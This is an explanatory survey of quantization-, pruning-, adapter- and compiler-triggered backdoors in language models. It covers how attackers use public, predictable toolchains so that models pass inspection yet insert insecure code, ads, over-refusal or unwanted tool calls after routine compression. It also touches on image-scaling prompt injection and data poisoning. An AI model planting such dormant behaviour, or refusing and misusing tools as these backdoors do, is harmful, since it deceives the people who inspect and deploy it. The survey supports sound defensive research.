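# Predictable deterministic toolchains as an attack surface in machine learning

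## How a predictable procedure lets an attacker compute in advance

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights; a large language model has billions of them. A training algorithm sets the weights by running the model on many examples, measuring how wrong the output is, and adjusting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Fine-tuning is a shorter second round of training, in which someone uses their own examples to adapt a finished model to a narrower job, such as answering medical questions. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so most people start from weights that someone else has published on an open model hub, a website where anyone can upload or download models. Hugging Face, the best-known hub, hosts millions of fine-tuned models, according to *Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025).

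Between release and use, a model usually goes through some standard procedures. Users store its weights with fewer bits to save memory (quantization), delete the weights that matter least (pruning), fine-tune it, or compile it into faster code. Developers also filter web pages before training on them, and online services shrink pictures and split text into short pieces, called tokens, before a model receives them. The toolchain is the whole sequence of such procedures. It matters for security because people tend to inspect an object before it goes through the toolchain and use it afterwards. The inspected artefact is the file, model or input that someone checks, and the deployed artefact is the same object after the toolchain has transformed it.

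The validation–deployment gap is the difference between the behaviour that someone checked and the behaviour that someone deploys. The term comes from *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026). The paper applies it to a pipeline in which a tester evaluates a model at full precision (with its weights as released), a user quantizes it afterwards, and nobody repeats the security tests. The same gap can open around any other step of the toolchain. Usually it only reduces quality slightly, but it becomes a security problem when someone prepares an object to exploit it.

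### The object and its transformed version

An object $a$ is inspected, and a procedure $T$ then turns it into the deployed object $T(a)$. The attacker looks for an $a$ that passes the inspection while $T(a)$ behaves as the attacker wants. If $T$ is public, the attacker can run it privately on as many candidates as the budget allows and publish only the one that works. An honest user then applies $T$ and unknowingly completes the attack.

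*Fewer Weights, More Problems* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025), a study of pruning, stresses that the adversary is passive at the moment of activation. In an ordinary backdoor attack, by contrast, someone must later feed the model a secret trigger phrase. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches in *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?*, building models that misbehave only when a trigger word appears and the user has switched on a standard speed optimization. In some of their settings the weight file never changes, and $T$ is just a different way of running it.

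Why should a suitable $a$ exist at all? One reason is that many procedures send a large number of different objects to the same result. Rounding is the simplest case. A basic quantizer replaces each weight $w$ with the nearest multiple of a step size $s$:

$$\hat{w} = s \cdot \text{round}(w/s)$$

Suppose $s = 1$, so that the procedure rounds to whole numbers, and a toy model with three weights misbehaves whenever their sum exceeds 2.5. An attacker publishes the weights (0.6, 0.6, 0.6). The inspector gets a total of 1.8 and finds nothing wrong. The user then rounds the weights to (1, 1, 1), which total 3, so the model misbehaves. A benign model with weights (0.4, 0.6, 0.8) also totals 1.8, but it rounds to (0, 1, 1), which totals only 2. Its rounding errors (−0.4, +0.4 and +0.2) mostly cancel, whereas the attacker chose weights whose errors are all +0.4 and add up.

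The attacker can find such weights by working backwards from the harmful result, (1, 1, 1). Any weight between 0.5 and 1.5 rounds to 1, so the attacker can move the total anywhere between 1.5 and 4.5 without changing what the user ends up with. More generally, Dardini and colleagues state that under uniform rounding each weight has an interval of width $s$ around its stored value, and the models that round to the same stored model fill a box with one side per weight. They also prove that two models in the same box can behave differently whenever one weight has room to move and some output depends on it.

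That proof establishes only that there is a difference somewhere in the box, while an attacker needs the box to contain both a well-behaved model and a harmful one. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) concede that nothing guarantees enough room for this, but they found by experiment that real language models often have it.

The other reason is that an attacker may be able to predict the direction in which a procedure will change a model. The simplest form of pruning deletes the weights closest to zero. Suppose the toy model has four weights, (2, 2, −1, −1), with a harmless total of 2. A user who deletes the half closest to zero gets (2, 2, 0, 0), which raises the total to 4. The attacker made the harmful weights large and the weights that offset them small, so that pruning would delete only the offsetting ones.

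Where no neat formula describes $T$, the attacker can put a surrogate in its place, a cheap imitation of the downstream procedure, and search for an $a$ that does well on both counts:

$$\min_a \; L_{\text{check}}(a) + \lambda \, L_{\text{attack}}(T(a))$$

Here $L_{\text{check}}$ is small when the object looks innocent, $L_{\text{attack}}$ is small when the transformed object does what the attacker wants, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Gloaguen and colleagues' attack on fine-tuning has essentially this form, with a short simulated fine-tuning run as the surrogate. All these attacks are transformation-triggered, meaning they stay dormant until an honest user applies a standard procedure.

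### Public, deterministic, predictable, sensitive

Determinism is only one of four properties involved in this kind of attack, and a procedure often has some of them without the others. A procedure is public if anyone can read how it works and run a copy. It is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output. It is predictable on average if an outsider can forecast its typical effect, even without forecasting each run. It is sensitive if a tiny change in the input can change the output a great deal.

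A public procedure can be nondeterministic. Any developer can download cuDNN, Nvidia's library of neural network operations, but by default its results vary slightly from run to run. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) measured a variation of 0.003% in one test and estimated that eliminating the variation reduces the library's speed by about 15%.

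Deterministic procedures can be harmless. Lossless compression makes a file of weights smaller and then restores every bit. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) contrasts this with quantization, a lossy method that inevitably alters a model's outputs. *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (2026) also emphasizes the guarantee of identical results. An attacker cannot exploit the compression step because the model that runs is the same one the inspector checked.

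Compilers, which translate a model into fast code for a particular chip, fall somewhere between. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, distinguish three grades of equivalence. A compiled model may give exactly the same scores as the original on every possible input, the same final decision on every input, or the same decision on the inputs that were tested. One of their examples is a compiler that simplifies $((0.1x + 0.3) - 0.1)/\sqrt{1.0}$ to $0.1x + 0.2$. The two are mathematically equal, but a computer rounds after each operation, so a different order of operations can give a slightly different answer. Across three widely used compilers, the scores always differed, by at most about one part in a million, while the decisions agreed on all 100 sampled inputs in every setting. Testing can establish only this weakest grade of equivalence, and an attacker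 can choose an input outside the sample.

A procedure can include randomness and still be predictable. Suppose the quantizer in the toy example first adds a random amount between −0.05 and +0.05 to each weight. A weight of 0.6 becomes a value between 0.55 and 0.65, which still rounds to 1 every time. If the noise grows to ±0.2, some of the attacker's weights will round down, but an attacker who knows about the noise can publish (0.75, 0.75, 0.75) instead. The total is 2.25, which passes inspection, and no weight can fall below 0.55, so all three still round to 1.

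Fine-tuning is harder to predict, because the attacker knows neither the user's examples nor the user's settings. Gloaguen and colleagues simulated 50 steps of fine-tuning on a general-purpose dataset, then acted as users who trained for 2,000 steps on data of their own choosing. In their test of planted advertising, the behaviour appeared after fine-tuning on three of the four datasets and hardly at all on the fourth. This is a poor prediction compared with what is possible for rounding, but it is probably good enough for an attacker who publishes once and waits for many downloads. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that an attack need only succeed in a non-negligible share of cases to be a serious threat.

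A fully deterministic training procedure can be so sensitive to small changes that its results on individual images are very hard to forecast, even though its overall accuracy is quite easy to forecast. Summers and Dinneen trained a small image classifier with every source of randomness fixed, then trained it again after changing a single starting weight by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows. After three passes through the data, one model classified about 41% of the test images correctly and the other about 31%. By the end of training, both were roughly 90% accurate. Over 100 such runs, pairs of finished models disagreed on 10.6% of the test images, but the standard deviation of their accuracy was only about 0.2 percentage points. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) similarly reports that repeated training runs differ substantially on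 a particular test set but very little on the wider population of inputs from which that set is drawn. This suggests that sensitivity would hamper an attack aimed at one particular image more than an attack aimed at a general behavior, such as refusing harmless requests.

Models also differ in how sensitive they are to small changes. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş et al., 2025) shows that changing one weight early in training reliably makes two otherwise identical runs diverge, that this effect fades quickly as training goes on, and that pre-trained models are orders of magnitude more stable than freshly initialized ones. Summers and Dinneen saw a slower fade, but they measured the spread in accuracy under continuing randomness, not the result of a single change. The models people download from hubs are pre-trained, so an attacker who targets them is working with the more predictable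 kind. In some cases, though, more pre-training made a language model less stable.

### Honest tools and tampered tools

In all the attacks described so far, the user runs the official, unmodified program $T$, and it behaves exactly as documented. A different kind of attacker corrupts $T$ and leaves $a$ unchanged.

*Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such attack, QURA, in which malicious code inside the quantizer decides whether to round each weight up or down. In the toy example, the code would take the original weights (0.4, 0.6, 0.8), round 0.4 up where a normal quantizer rounds it down, and return (1, 1, 1). The model's owner has done nothing wrong, and inspecting the original weights could not reveal the problem. On VGG-16, a standard image classifier, the backdoor worked on every image containing the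 trigger and reduced accuracy by 0.8%.

Chen and colleagues reasonably present control of the quantizer as an advantage, because an attack on an honest quantizer may fail if the victim switches to a slightly different one. But the attacker must first get malicious code into the victim's software, by altering an open-source library or by running a dishonest quantization service. The victim can also run a clean copy of the tool on the same weights and calibration data (the sample inputs that some quantizers use to decide how to round) and compare the results. If the tool is deterministic, any difference is evidence of tampering. Determinism therefore helps users catch a dishonest tool, although it also helps a malicious publisher prepare a model for an honest one.

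### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers long ago rejected relying on secret procedures, even though secrecy is an obvious way to stop attackers from computing in advance. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher, among them that the system must "not demand secrecy" and may fall into enemy hands without harm, in the translation given by Gantmann and Akhawe in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*. Under this requirement, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, security should rest on the key alone. The reasoning applies reasonably well to machine learning, because a quantizer that thousands of people run cannot stay secret for long, and a defence that depends on its secrecy then fails for all of them at once.

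Kerckhoffs also required that the correspondents be able to change the key at will, a clause that Gantmann and Akhawe think people often forget. This half of his principle is more useful here because a standard toolchain typically has no key. Its entire method is public, so the attacker holds the complete system. On this view, the mistake is having nothing secret and changeable, rather than publishing the method. Address randomization gives ordinary software something similar to a key by loading a program at different places in memory on different runs.

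Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026) studied a neighbouring problem in *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, where an attacker shares a reprogrammable chip with a victim and infers from power use what kind of image the victim's model is processing. As a defence, they replaced each pixel value with another, using the same fixed rule for every image. The rule was easy to reconstruct. An attacker who retrained on images altered in the same way regained accuracy at the strongest setting, and the defence reduced the accuracy of the victim's own model more than the attacker's. They conclude that robust defences will need transformations that are random or depend on the input.

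The analogy with keys has a limit. An eavesdropper gains nothing by guessing most of a good cipher key correctly, but an attacker on a toolchain may not need to guess the random choice at all if one object works for nearly every value of it, as (0.75, 0.75, 0.75) did above.

### Attackers and victims

The least equipped attacker can only supply an input. The victim may be an online service that receives text meant to fool its safety filter, or a user who passes along an input that someone else made. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits' account of its own tests, describes pictures that look harmless at full size but reveal hidden instructions once an AI system shrinks them. A user who gives such a picture to an assistant may lose private data to whoever made it.

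An attacker who controls a web page can tamper with a model's training data before the model is trained. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) considers attackers who control a page for the long term, such as by buying an expired web address that a dataset still lists, and attackers who can edit a page only briefly. Brief access is enough if the timing is right. Wikipedia's official snapshots capture articles in a documented order, so an editor can predict to the minute when a given article will be captured. The attack first harms the developer who collects the data, then everyone who uses the resulting model.

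The model publisher has the most freedom, because it can change any weight and use as much computing time as the attack needs. In the threat model of Egashira and colleagues, who study quantization, the publisher can read the quantizer's code but cannot modify it, and does not control whether a user quantizes the model or which method they use. The sensible strategy is therefore to target the most popular methods. Dardini and colleagues distinguish an outsider, who must guess the victim's quantizer, from an insider at a vendor or integrator, who knows it in advance. This knowledge matters because, in their tests, an attack prepared for one quantizer often failed under another.

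## Quantization and the weights that round to the same value

Quantization can save a lot of memory. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with seven billion weights, which takes up about 26 GB at 32 bits per weight and about 3.3 GB at 4 bits, small enough for a home computer. But 4 bits can distinguish only 16 values. A quantizer with a single step size for the whole model, like the one in the toy examples above, would use those values badly, because some parts of a model have much larger weights than others. Common quantizers therefore divide the weights into small blocks and choose a separate scale for each block.

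### Rounding a block of weights

Egashira and colleagues, whose 2024 attack on language models is the starting point for most later work, describe three popular formats with one procedure. The formats are LLM.int8(), which uses 8 bits per weight, and NF4 and FP4, which use 4. Let $s$ be the size of the largest weight in a block, ignoring its sign. The quantizer divides every weight in the block by $s$, which puts them all between −1 and 1, and rounds each result to the nearest value on a fixed list. It stores each weight's position on the list, and stores $s$ once for the whole block. When the model runs, the software multiplies back:

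$$\hat{w}_i = s \cdot \alpha_j$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the listed value nearest to $w_i/s$. The three formats differ only in their lists.

Suppose the list is (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1) and a block contains the weights 0.8, 0.3, −0.5 and 0.1. The largest is 0.8, so $s = 0.8$.

| Released weight | Divided by 0.8 | Nearest listed value | Weight after quantization | Room to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | none |
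| 0.3 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| −0.5 | −0.625 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.6 to −0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 to 0.2 |

The last column follows from the rounding rule. A weight rounds to $\alpha_j$ as long as $w_i/s$ is closer to $\alpha_j$ than to the values on either side of it, which means that it lies between the two midpoints. Multiplying by $s$ gives the interval for the weight itself:

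$$s \cdot \frac{\alpha_{j-1}+\alpha_j}{2} \;<\; w_i \;<\; s \cdot \frac{\alpha_j+\alpha_{j+1}}{2}$$

The values at either end of the list have a neighbour on only one side, and the limit on the other side is $s$ or $-s$. In the example, multiplying the midpoints ±0.25 and ±0.75 by 0.8 gives ±0.2 and ±0.6.

The largest weight has no room to change because it sets the scale for the others. Raising it from 0.8 to 1.4 would move the rounding boundaries to ±0.35 and ±1.05, and 0.3 would round down to 0 instead of up to 0.7. An attacker who wants the rest of the block to keep its rounded values therefore leaves the largest weight unchanged.

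Suppose the toy model misbehaves whenever the block's total exceeds 0.5. The released weights total 0.7 and the quantized ones 0.8, so the model is harmful in both forms and would fail an inspection. The attacker changes the three free weights to 0.25, −0.55 and −0.1, which lowers the total to 0.4, and the model now passes. Every weight is still inside its interval, so the user's quantizer still turns the block into (0.8, 0.4, −0.4, 0), which totals 0.8 and makes the model misbehave.

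### From image classifiers to language models

Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021) tried the idea on image classifiers in *Qu-ANTI-zation* before it was used on language models. They first checked whether quantization would do serious damage by accident. They added random noise to a small classifier's weights 40 separate times, and quantizing the resulting models reduced accuracy by roughly 10% at most.

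They then trained a single set of weights to give right answers at 32 bits and wrong answers after rounding. One of their models, a ResNet18 that sorts small photographs into ten classes, was right on 93.2% of test images at 32 bits and on 10.0% at 8 bits, which is no better than guessing. A ResNet18 trained without the attack scored 93.6% at both. The effect is surprisingly large, given that 8-bit rounding changes each weight very little. In a more selective version of the attack, accuracy on one class fell from 98.9% to zero at 8 bits, while accuracy on the other nine stayed at about 92%.

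Training toward both goals at once can be difficult because the full-precision and quantized models share the same weights. In *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021) found this training extremely hard to stabilize, because they could not easily find updates that planted a backdoor in the quantized model without also planting it in the full-precision one. Hong and colleagues' results show that joint training can work for at least some goals, but Ma and colleagues went on to split the training into two stages. They first planted the backdoor in both models, then removed it from only the full-precision one, under constraints meant to keep the quantized model unchanged.

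Egashira and colleagues carried this method over to language models, in three steps:

1. Fine-tune a harmless model until it misbehaves both in full precision and after quantization.
2. Compute the interval for every weight that the quantizer will round, and freeze the largest weight in each block.
3. Fine-tune again on good behaviour. After each training step, move any weight that has left its interval back to the nearest edge, a technique known as projected gradient descent.

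The quantized model cannot change during step 3, so it keeps the implanted behaviour even if the training completely removes it from the full-precision model. To target several quantization formats at once, the attacker computes the intervals for each format and keeps only their overlap.

In one test, the implanted behaviour was writing insecure code. For the first step, the researchers reversed SafeCoder, a published method for training models to write safer code, so that the model learned to prefer the vulnerable examples. For the last step, they used SafeCoder as intended. They then used an automatic code analyser to check the models' output for four kinds of vulnerability in Python.

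Before the attack, 70.5% of the code written by StarCoder-3b, a coding model with three billion weights, was secure. The attacked version reached 82.6% in full precision, but only 2.8% after quantization with LLM.int8(), 5.6% with NF4 and 7.2% with FP4. On HumanEval, a test of programming ability, it scored 23.6% in full precision and about 20% when quantized, compared with 20.2% for the original. Someone comparing the two models' published scores would have had good reason to choose the attacked one.

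The attack was less reliable with other behaviours. Egashira and colleagues trained Gemma-2b to mention McDonald's in its answers, and it did so in 0.13% of them at full precision and in up to 74.7% after quantization. The highest figure for Phi-2 was 45.3%. When they trained the same two models to refuse harmless requests, the quantized versions refused at most 39.1%. Safety training offered little protection. Phi-3, whose developers had trained it specifically for safety, mentioned McDonald's in 72.3% of answers after quantization with LLM.int8() and in about half with the 4-bit formats.

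The behaviour survives the repair almost entirely because of the intervals. When the researchers repaired StarCoder-1b without them, the quantized model became about as secure as the full-precision one. When they used the intervals, the two models' security differed by at least 53.2 percentage points in every format. Keeping the weights inside the intervals added only 18 minutes to a repair that otherwise took 66. Ma and colleagues' version included an extra term in the training objective to preserve the quantized model's behaviour. Restoring that term widened the gap by less than 4 points and raised the running time to more than 41 hours, so the researchers left it out of the 2024 attack.

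### Why large weights help the attacker

The width of an interval is proportional to $s$, so doubling the largest weight in a block doubles the width of the intervals for all the others. Among the models they attacked, Egashira and colleagues found that Phi-2 has more large weights than StarCoder-1b and that its intervals are almost twice as wide. The attack produced a gap in code security of up to 80.1 points in Phi-2 and 56.3 in StarCoder-1b.

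Larger weights produce wider intervals as a matter of arithmetic. The evidence that wider intervals strengthen the attack comes mostly from this one comparison, and the two models differ in other ways too. StarCoder-3b, from the same family as the weaker case, showed a gap of 79.8 points. Even so, the extra room probably helps the attacker.

### A more complicated quantizer

In LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4, a single weight determines each block's scale, and anyone can identify that weight. Many people who run models locally use more elaborate formats, and for a while it was reasonable to hope that the complexity would protect them. GGUF, the file format of the popular programs llama.cpp and ollama, includes a family of formats called k-quants, which use 2 to 6 bits per weight. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) reports over 70,000 shared k-quant models with over 100 million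 downloads.

A k-quant quantizer searches for its scales instead of calculating them from the largest weight. It splits each block of 256 weights into subblocks of 16 or 32 and tries several scales for each subblock to find the one with the smallest overall rounding error. Some versions also search for an offset to add to every weight. The quantizer then rounds the scales too. Every weight in a subblock therefore influences the scale, and moving one weight can shift the boundaries for all the others, so an attacker can no longer work out an exact interval for each weight.

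The 2025 attack instead estimates the interval by letting each weight move only between its original value and its quantized value. In the toy block, quantization turns 0.3 into 0.4, so the estimated interval is 0.3 to 0.4, while the exact one is 0.2 to 0.6. Moving a weight toward its quantized value reduces its rounding error, so the quantizer is likely, but not certain, to produce the same result. The attacker also freezes the highest and lowest weights in each subblock, and the subblocks that determine the scale for the whole group of 256.

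With those scales frozen, about 80% of the quantized values stayed the same, and the attack worked even though the rest changed. On Llama 3.1-8B, in one 5-bit format, freezing them raised the share of answers mentioning McDonald's from 1.7% to 84.6%. The estimated intervals were also much narrower than necessary. On LLM.int8() and NF4, where exact intervals are available, the estimates were only a quarter to a third as wide, but they still left enough room to produce a full-precision model that wrote more secure code than the original.

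Covering several k-quants with one file is harder because one format might round a weight up while another rounds it down. The two estimated intervals would then touch only at the weight's current value, leaving the attacker no room to change it. The researchers widened the smaller intervals to get around this, at some risk of changing the quantized model. A single file then worked against nine formats, though unevenly. In the security test, all the code the attacked Llama model wrote in full precision was free of the tested vulnerabilities, compared with 71.5% for the original model. After quantization, between 11.3% and 44.4% of the attacked model's code was free of them, depending on the format. The share of answers mentioning McDonald's ranged from 23.9% to 85.9%.

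Searching for scales during GGUF conversion takes more computing time than simple rounding, so volunteers often convert a model once and upload the results for others. The person who runs the harmful version may never have downloaded the full-precision file that passed inspection, and the volunteer who converted it has done nothing wrong.

### Where the intervals stop working

Whether a quantizer resists the GGUF attack depends partly on which behaviour the attacker wants. Egashira and colleagues tested the attack, without redesigning it, on two other quantizers, HQQ and GPTQ, using a small Qwen2.5 model. HQQ, like the k-quants, optimizes the rounding from the weights alone, while GPTQ also uses calibration data. In the code test, the attack worked almost as well on HQQ as on GGUF (13.0% secure code after quantization, against 12.5%), and on GPTQ it still produced a gap of 53.4 points. But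 quantized models mentioned McDonald's in only 1.3% of answers under HQQ and 1.1% under GPTQ, compared with 40.2% under GGUF.

*AGENTQ* (Liu and Yan, 2026), a study of models that operate software tools, offers a good explanation of why the interval method fails under GPTQ. Whenever GPTQ rounds a weight, it adjusts other weights to compensate for the error. If it rounds 0.3 up to 0.4, for instance, it might lower a neighbouring weight before rounding that one. A weight's final value therefore depends on how its neighbours were rounded, and small movements inside the intervals can add up until another weight crosses a boundary. In Liu and Yan's test, the interval method had a 0% success rate under GPTQ. The harmful model did misbehave under GPTQ before the repair, so the attacker could implant the behaviour but could not preserve it through the repair.

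AWQ also uses calibration data, but Liu and Yan point out that it rounds each weight independently on a fixed grid. The same attack succeeded against AWQ 87% of the time. Whether a quantizer passes errors from one weight to another therefore seems to matter more than whether it uses calibration data. Hong and colleagues found something similar in 2021. A quantizer that used second-order information (roughly, how the effects of changing different weights interact), as GPTQ does, showed some resistance to their attacks.

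### Outliers that flatten their neighbours

Interval attacks are designed to keep the quantized model unchanged while the full-precision model changes. Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026), in *Widening the Gap*, instead make the quantizer cause a large, predictable change. They exploit the way one very large weight, an outlier, can make the other weights in its block round to zero.

Suppose the attacker replaces 0.8 with 4 in the toy block, making it (4, 0.3, −0.5, 0.1) with $s = 4$. Dividing by 4 gives 1, 0.075, −0.125 and 0.025. The last three are all closer to 0 than to ±0.5, so the quantized block is (4, 0, 0, 0). Any other weight between −1 and 1 would also have rounded to 0. The attacker can therefore choose which parts of the model will collapse under quantization by choosing which blocks receive outliers. As in the earlier toy example of pruning, if the model behaves well only because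 certain small weights suppress a harmful tendency, removing those weights releases it.

Zhan and colleagues report high success rates in three attack scenarios against GPTQ, AWQ and GGUF's I-quants, a family of formats that use calibration data. Their method does not require knowing exactly where the rounding boundaries lie, which probably explains why GPTQ's adjustments do not stop it, since a small correction to a weight of 0.3 will not move it past 1. They also write that earlier attacks had consistently failed against the more sophisticated quantizers. This is slightly overstated, because the GGUF attack produced a 53.4-point gap under GPTQ, but theirs was the first to work on such quantizers across a range of behaviours.

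### Implanting a stronger behaviour

Refusal rates of 39% and advertising rates of 45% might suggest that quantization can hide only so much. Song and colleagues found that a large part of the limit came from the way earlier attackers had implanted the behaviour. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards the model for producing the harmful response. Their contrastive method also pushes it away from the harmless one. Let $L_{\text{harm}}$ and $L_{\text{benign}}$ measure how badly the model predicts the harmful and harmless responses to the same prompt. The training minimizes

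$$\max(0,\; a\,L_{\text{harm}} - b\,L_{\text{benign}} + m) + \lambda\,L_{\text{harm}}^2$$

where $a$, $b$ and $\lambda$ are weightings. The first part stays above zero until the model favours the harmful response by a margin that $m$ controls. The second part rewards the harmful response in its own right. In the clean-up phase the two responses swap roles, and the usual intervals protect the quantized model.

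On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the 2024 method produced advertising in 23–25% of the quantized model's responses, depending on the format, and the contrastive method in 69–76%. The contrastive method also raised the rate of refusing harmless requests from 18–25% to 63–73%, and the rate of jailbreaks, in which the model complies with dangerous requests, from 82–89% to 94–96%. The jailbreak figures are probably too high for both methods, because the test counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as successful, even if it was useless. In full precision, the attacked models scored about 3 or 4 points lower than the original on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, a difference few users would notice.

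Song and colleagues also tested the parts of the formula separately on a smaller model. Implanting the advertising with only the second part gave success rates of 27% to 45%, compared with 76% to 83% for both parts. The first part alone achieved nothing, because a model can satisfy it by predicting both responses badly, as long as it predicts the harmless one worse. The choice of formula for the clean-up phase made much less difference, as expected, because the intervals prevent the clean-up from altering the quantized model. These results also mean that an attacker can improve on the success rates in the 2024 study through better training, without learning anything new about the quantizer. A short version of the whole attack took only about seven minutes on eight data-centre GPUs for a model with one billion weights.

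### Models that use tools

In all these tests, a person reads the output and might notice that it is wrong. With an agent, a model that carries out tasks by sending structured commands to other software, there may be nobody reading the output. Liu and Yan first applied the 2024 method to agents directly. The attack survived quantization, but the agents became unusable. When a harmless request called for one command, a quantized agent sent about five on average. The receiving software would probably reject this output, and a user would probably delete the model.

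Liu and Yan attribute this to how widely the older method spreads its changes. The ability to format a command correctly seems fragile and seems to depend on particular layers of the model. Their version, AgentQ, implants the behaviour through a small, restricted set of changes to the earlier layers and leaves the later ones alone. Across six models and three kinds of attack, the success rate was zero in full precision and between 76% and 100% after quantization. These figures are for whichever of the three formats worked best in each case, so the rate might be lower in another format. In one comparison, AgentQ's agents still sent too many commands in response to 22% of harmless requests, compared with 70% for the older method.

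AgentQ adds a trigger, so the quantized agent is supposed to misbehave only when a certain phrase appears in the user's request or in something the agent reads while working. In the main tests, quantized agents never called the attacker's chosen tool on ordinary inputs without the phrase. In a more realistic trial, Liu and Yan ran one file of weights on two servers, one at 16 bits and one in NF4, and asked both agents to calculate the return on an investment. The request did not contain the trigger phrase. The 16-bit agent called the calculator and stopped. The NF4 agent called the calculator but then sent nine unwanted reports to a diagnostics tool, and it called that tool in all ten repetitions.

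Liu and Yan trace the discrepancy to their test data. The ordinary requests in the main tests did not list the diagnostics tool, whereas a real company would probably offer its agent the full set of tools every time. The agent therefore did well on ordinary requests partly because it had no opportunity to misuse the diagnostics tool.

### An attack in an adapter

So far the attacker has always published the whole model. A cautious user might download the base model from its original developer and take only an adapter from a stranger. An adapter is a small file that customizes a model for a particular job. The usual kind, called LoRA, stores two narrow matrices whose product is added to the model's original weights. The user can quantize the base model and leave the adapter in full precision.

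*Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker needs to supply only the adapter. Its attack, QHijack-LoRA, uses the base model's rounding errors as the trigger. In the toy block, quantization changes the four weights by 0, +0.1, +0.1 and −0.1. These changes are the same for everyone who applies the same quantizer, with the same settings, to the same public model, so the attacker can compute them beforehand. The attacker then trains the adapter to give right answers on the original base, but wrong answers for a chosen category of input when the rounding errors are added to the base. The input is identical in both cases, so the adapter can learn both behaviors only by responding to the rounding errors.

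Li and colleagues tested adapters for moderating content, judging the tone of financial news, and choosing which software function to call. The attack was meant to make the moderation adapter pass a certain category of unsafe content as safe. In full precision, the adapter did so for 7.3% of such inputs, the same error rate as the benign adapter it was based on. Under the five quantizers used in training, the rate was between 47.7% and 94.0%. The other two adapters gave the answer the attacker wanted in at most 1.3% of cases in full precision and in at least 88% after quantization.

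The attacker does not know which quantizer or settings the user will choose, and the attack's success depended on how much the rounding errors varied between them. The errors changed little between AWQ setups, and the attack remained almost as strong under AWQ setups not used in training. The errors changed more under GPTQ, where the function-calling adapter's success rate fell from 96.8% to 32.8% in the worst case. Li and colleagues had randomly varied the rounding errors during training to prepare for unfamiliar settings. Without this step, the financial adapter's average success rate under such settings was 43% instead of 75%.

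The adapters also worked with 4-bit quantizers that Li and colleagues had left out of training, including GGUF and HQQ, at rates between 40% and 78%. Under LLM.int8(), the rates were only 12% to 16%, probably because 8-bit rounding errors are too small for the adapter to respond to reliably.

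## Pruning, merging and compiling a released model

An attacker who targets pruning only has to predict which weights the user will delete, while one who targets quantization has to predict how a format will treat each weight. vLLM, a popular program for running language models, includes three pruning methods. Each one gives every weight an importance score and deletes the lowest-scoring weights by setting them to zero. The user chooses what share to delete, often half. Some users choose a 2:4 pattern, which deletes two of every four consecutive weights, because some chips can run such a model faster.

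### Three ways to score a weight

Magnitude pruning uses the size of the weight, $|w|$, as its score. Wanda also considers what the weight multiplies, since a small weight can matter a great deal if its input is large. Its score for a weight $w$ that acts on input number $j$ is

$$|w| \cdot \lVert x_j \rVert_2$$

where $\lVert x_j \rVert_2$ measures the overall size of that input across the calibration data. SparseGPT has the most complicated score:

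$$\frac{w^2}{\left[(X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}\right]_{jj}}$$

Here $X$ is the matrix of all calibration inputs, and $\lambda$ is a constant that keeps the calculation stable. If $\lambda$ is zero and the inputs are unrelated to one another, so that $X^\top X$ is diagonal, the formula reduces to the square of Wanda's score. SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the deleted ones, much as GPTQ does when it rounds.

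Suppose a row of a toy model has four weights.

| Weight | Size of its input | Magnitude score | Wanda score | Simplified SparseGPT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

A user who deletes half the row loses 0.5 and 0.2 with magnitude pruning, but −1 and 0.2 with either of the other methods. All three methods delete 0.2, but an attacker who does not know which one the user will apply cannot be sure whether −1 or 0.5 will be deleted.

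### Cancelling the harm with weights that will disappear

In their 2025 attack on pruning, Egashira and colleagues relied on weights that pruning was likely to delete, like the 0.2 in the first section's toy example. They computed Wanda scores for an ordinary model, using 512 samples of web text, and then fine-tuned it twice. The first round implanted a harmful behaviour by changing only the top-scoring half of the weights. The second round trained the model to behave well again by changing only the lowest-scoring 1% or 5%. Pruning then deletes the weights that cancel the harm and leaves most of the harmful ones in place.

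In most of the tests, pruning removed more than 99% of the weights that the second round of training had changed, as the attacker forecast. The forecast could have been wrong because the attacker scores the original model while the user scores the attacked one, probably with different calibration data. The second round of training also raises the scores of the weights it changes, but those weights started so low that they stayed near the bottom of the ranking. The share removed was lowest, at 91% to 94%, when SparseGPT used the 2:4 pattern, which must keep two weights in every group of four even if three score badly.

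Before pruning, the attacked version of Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 9.3% of dangerous requests, against 7.7% for the original. After pruning with Wanda removed half its weights, the rate rose to 93.0%. The same pruning raised the original model's rate to 22.0%, so some of the increase would have happened without the attack. When Wanda removed only 20% of the weights, the original model's rate was 9.3% and the attacked model's was 93.0%. An attacked Llama3.1-8B appeared safer than the original before pruning, with a rate of 2.0% against 7.3%.

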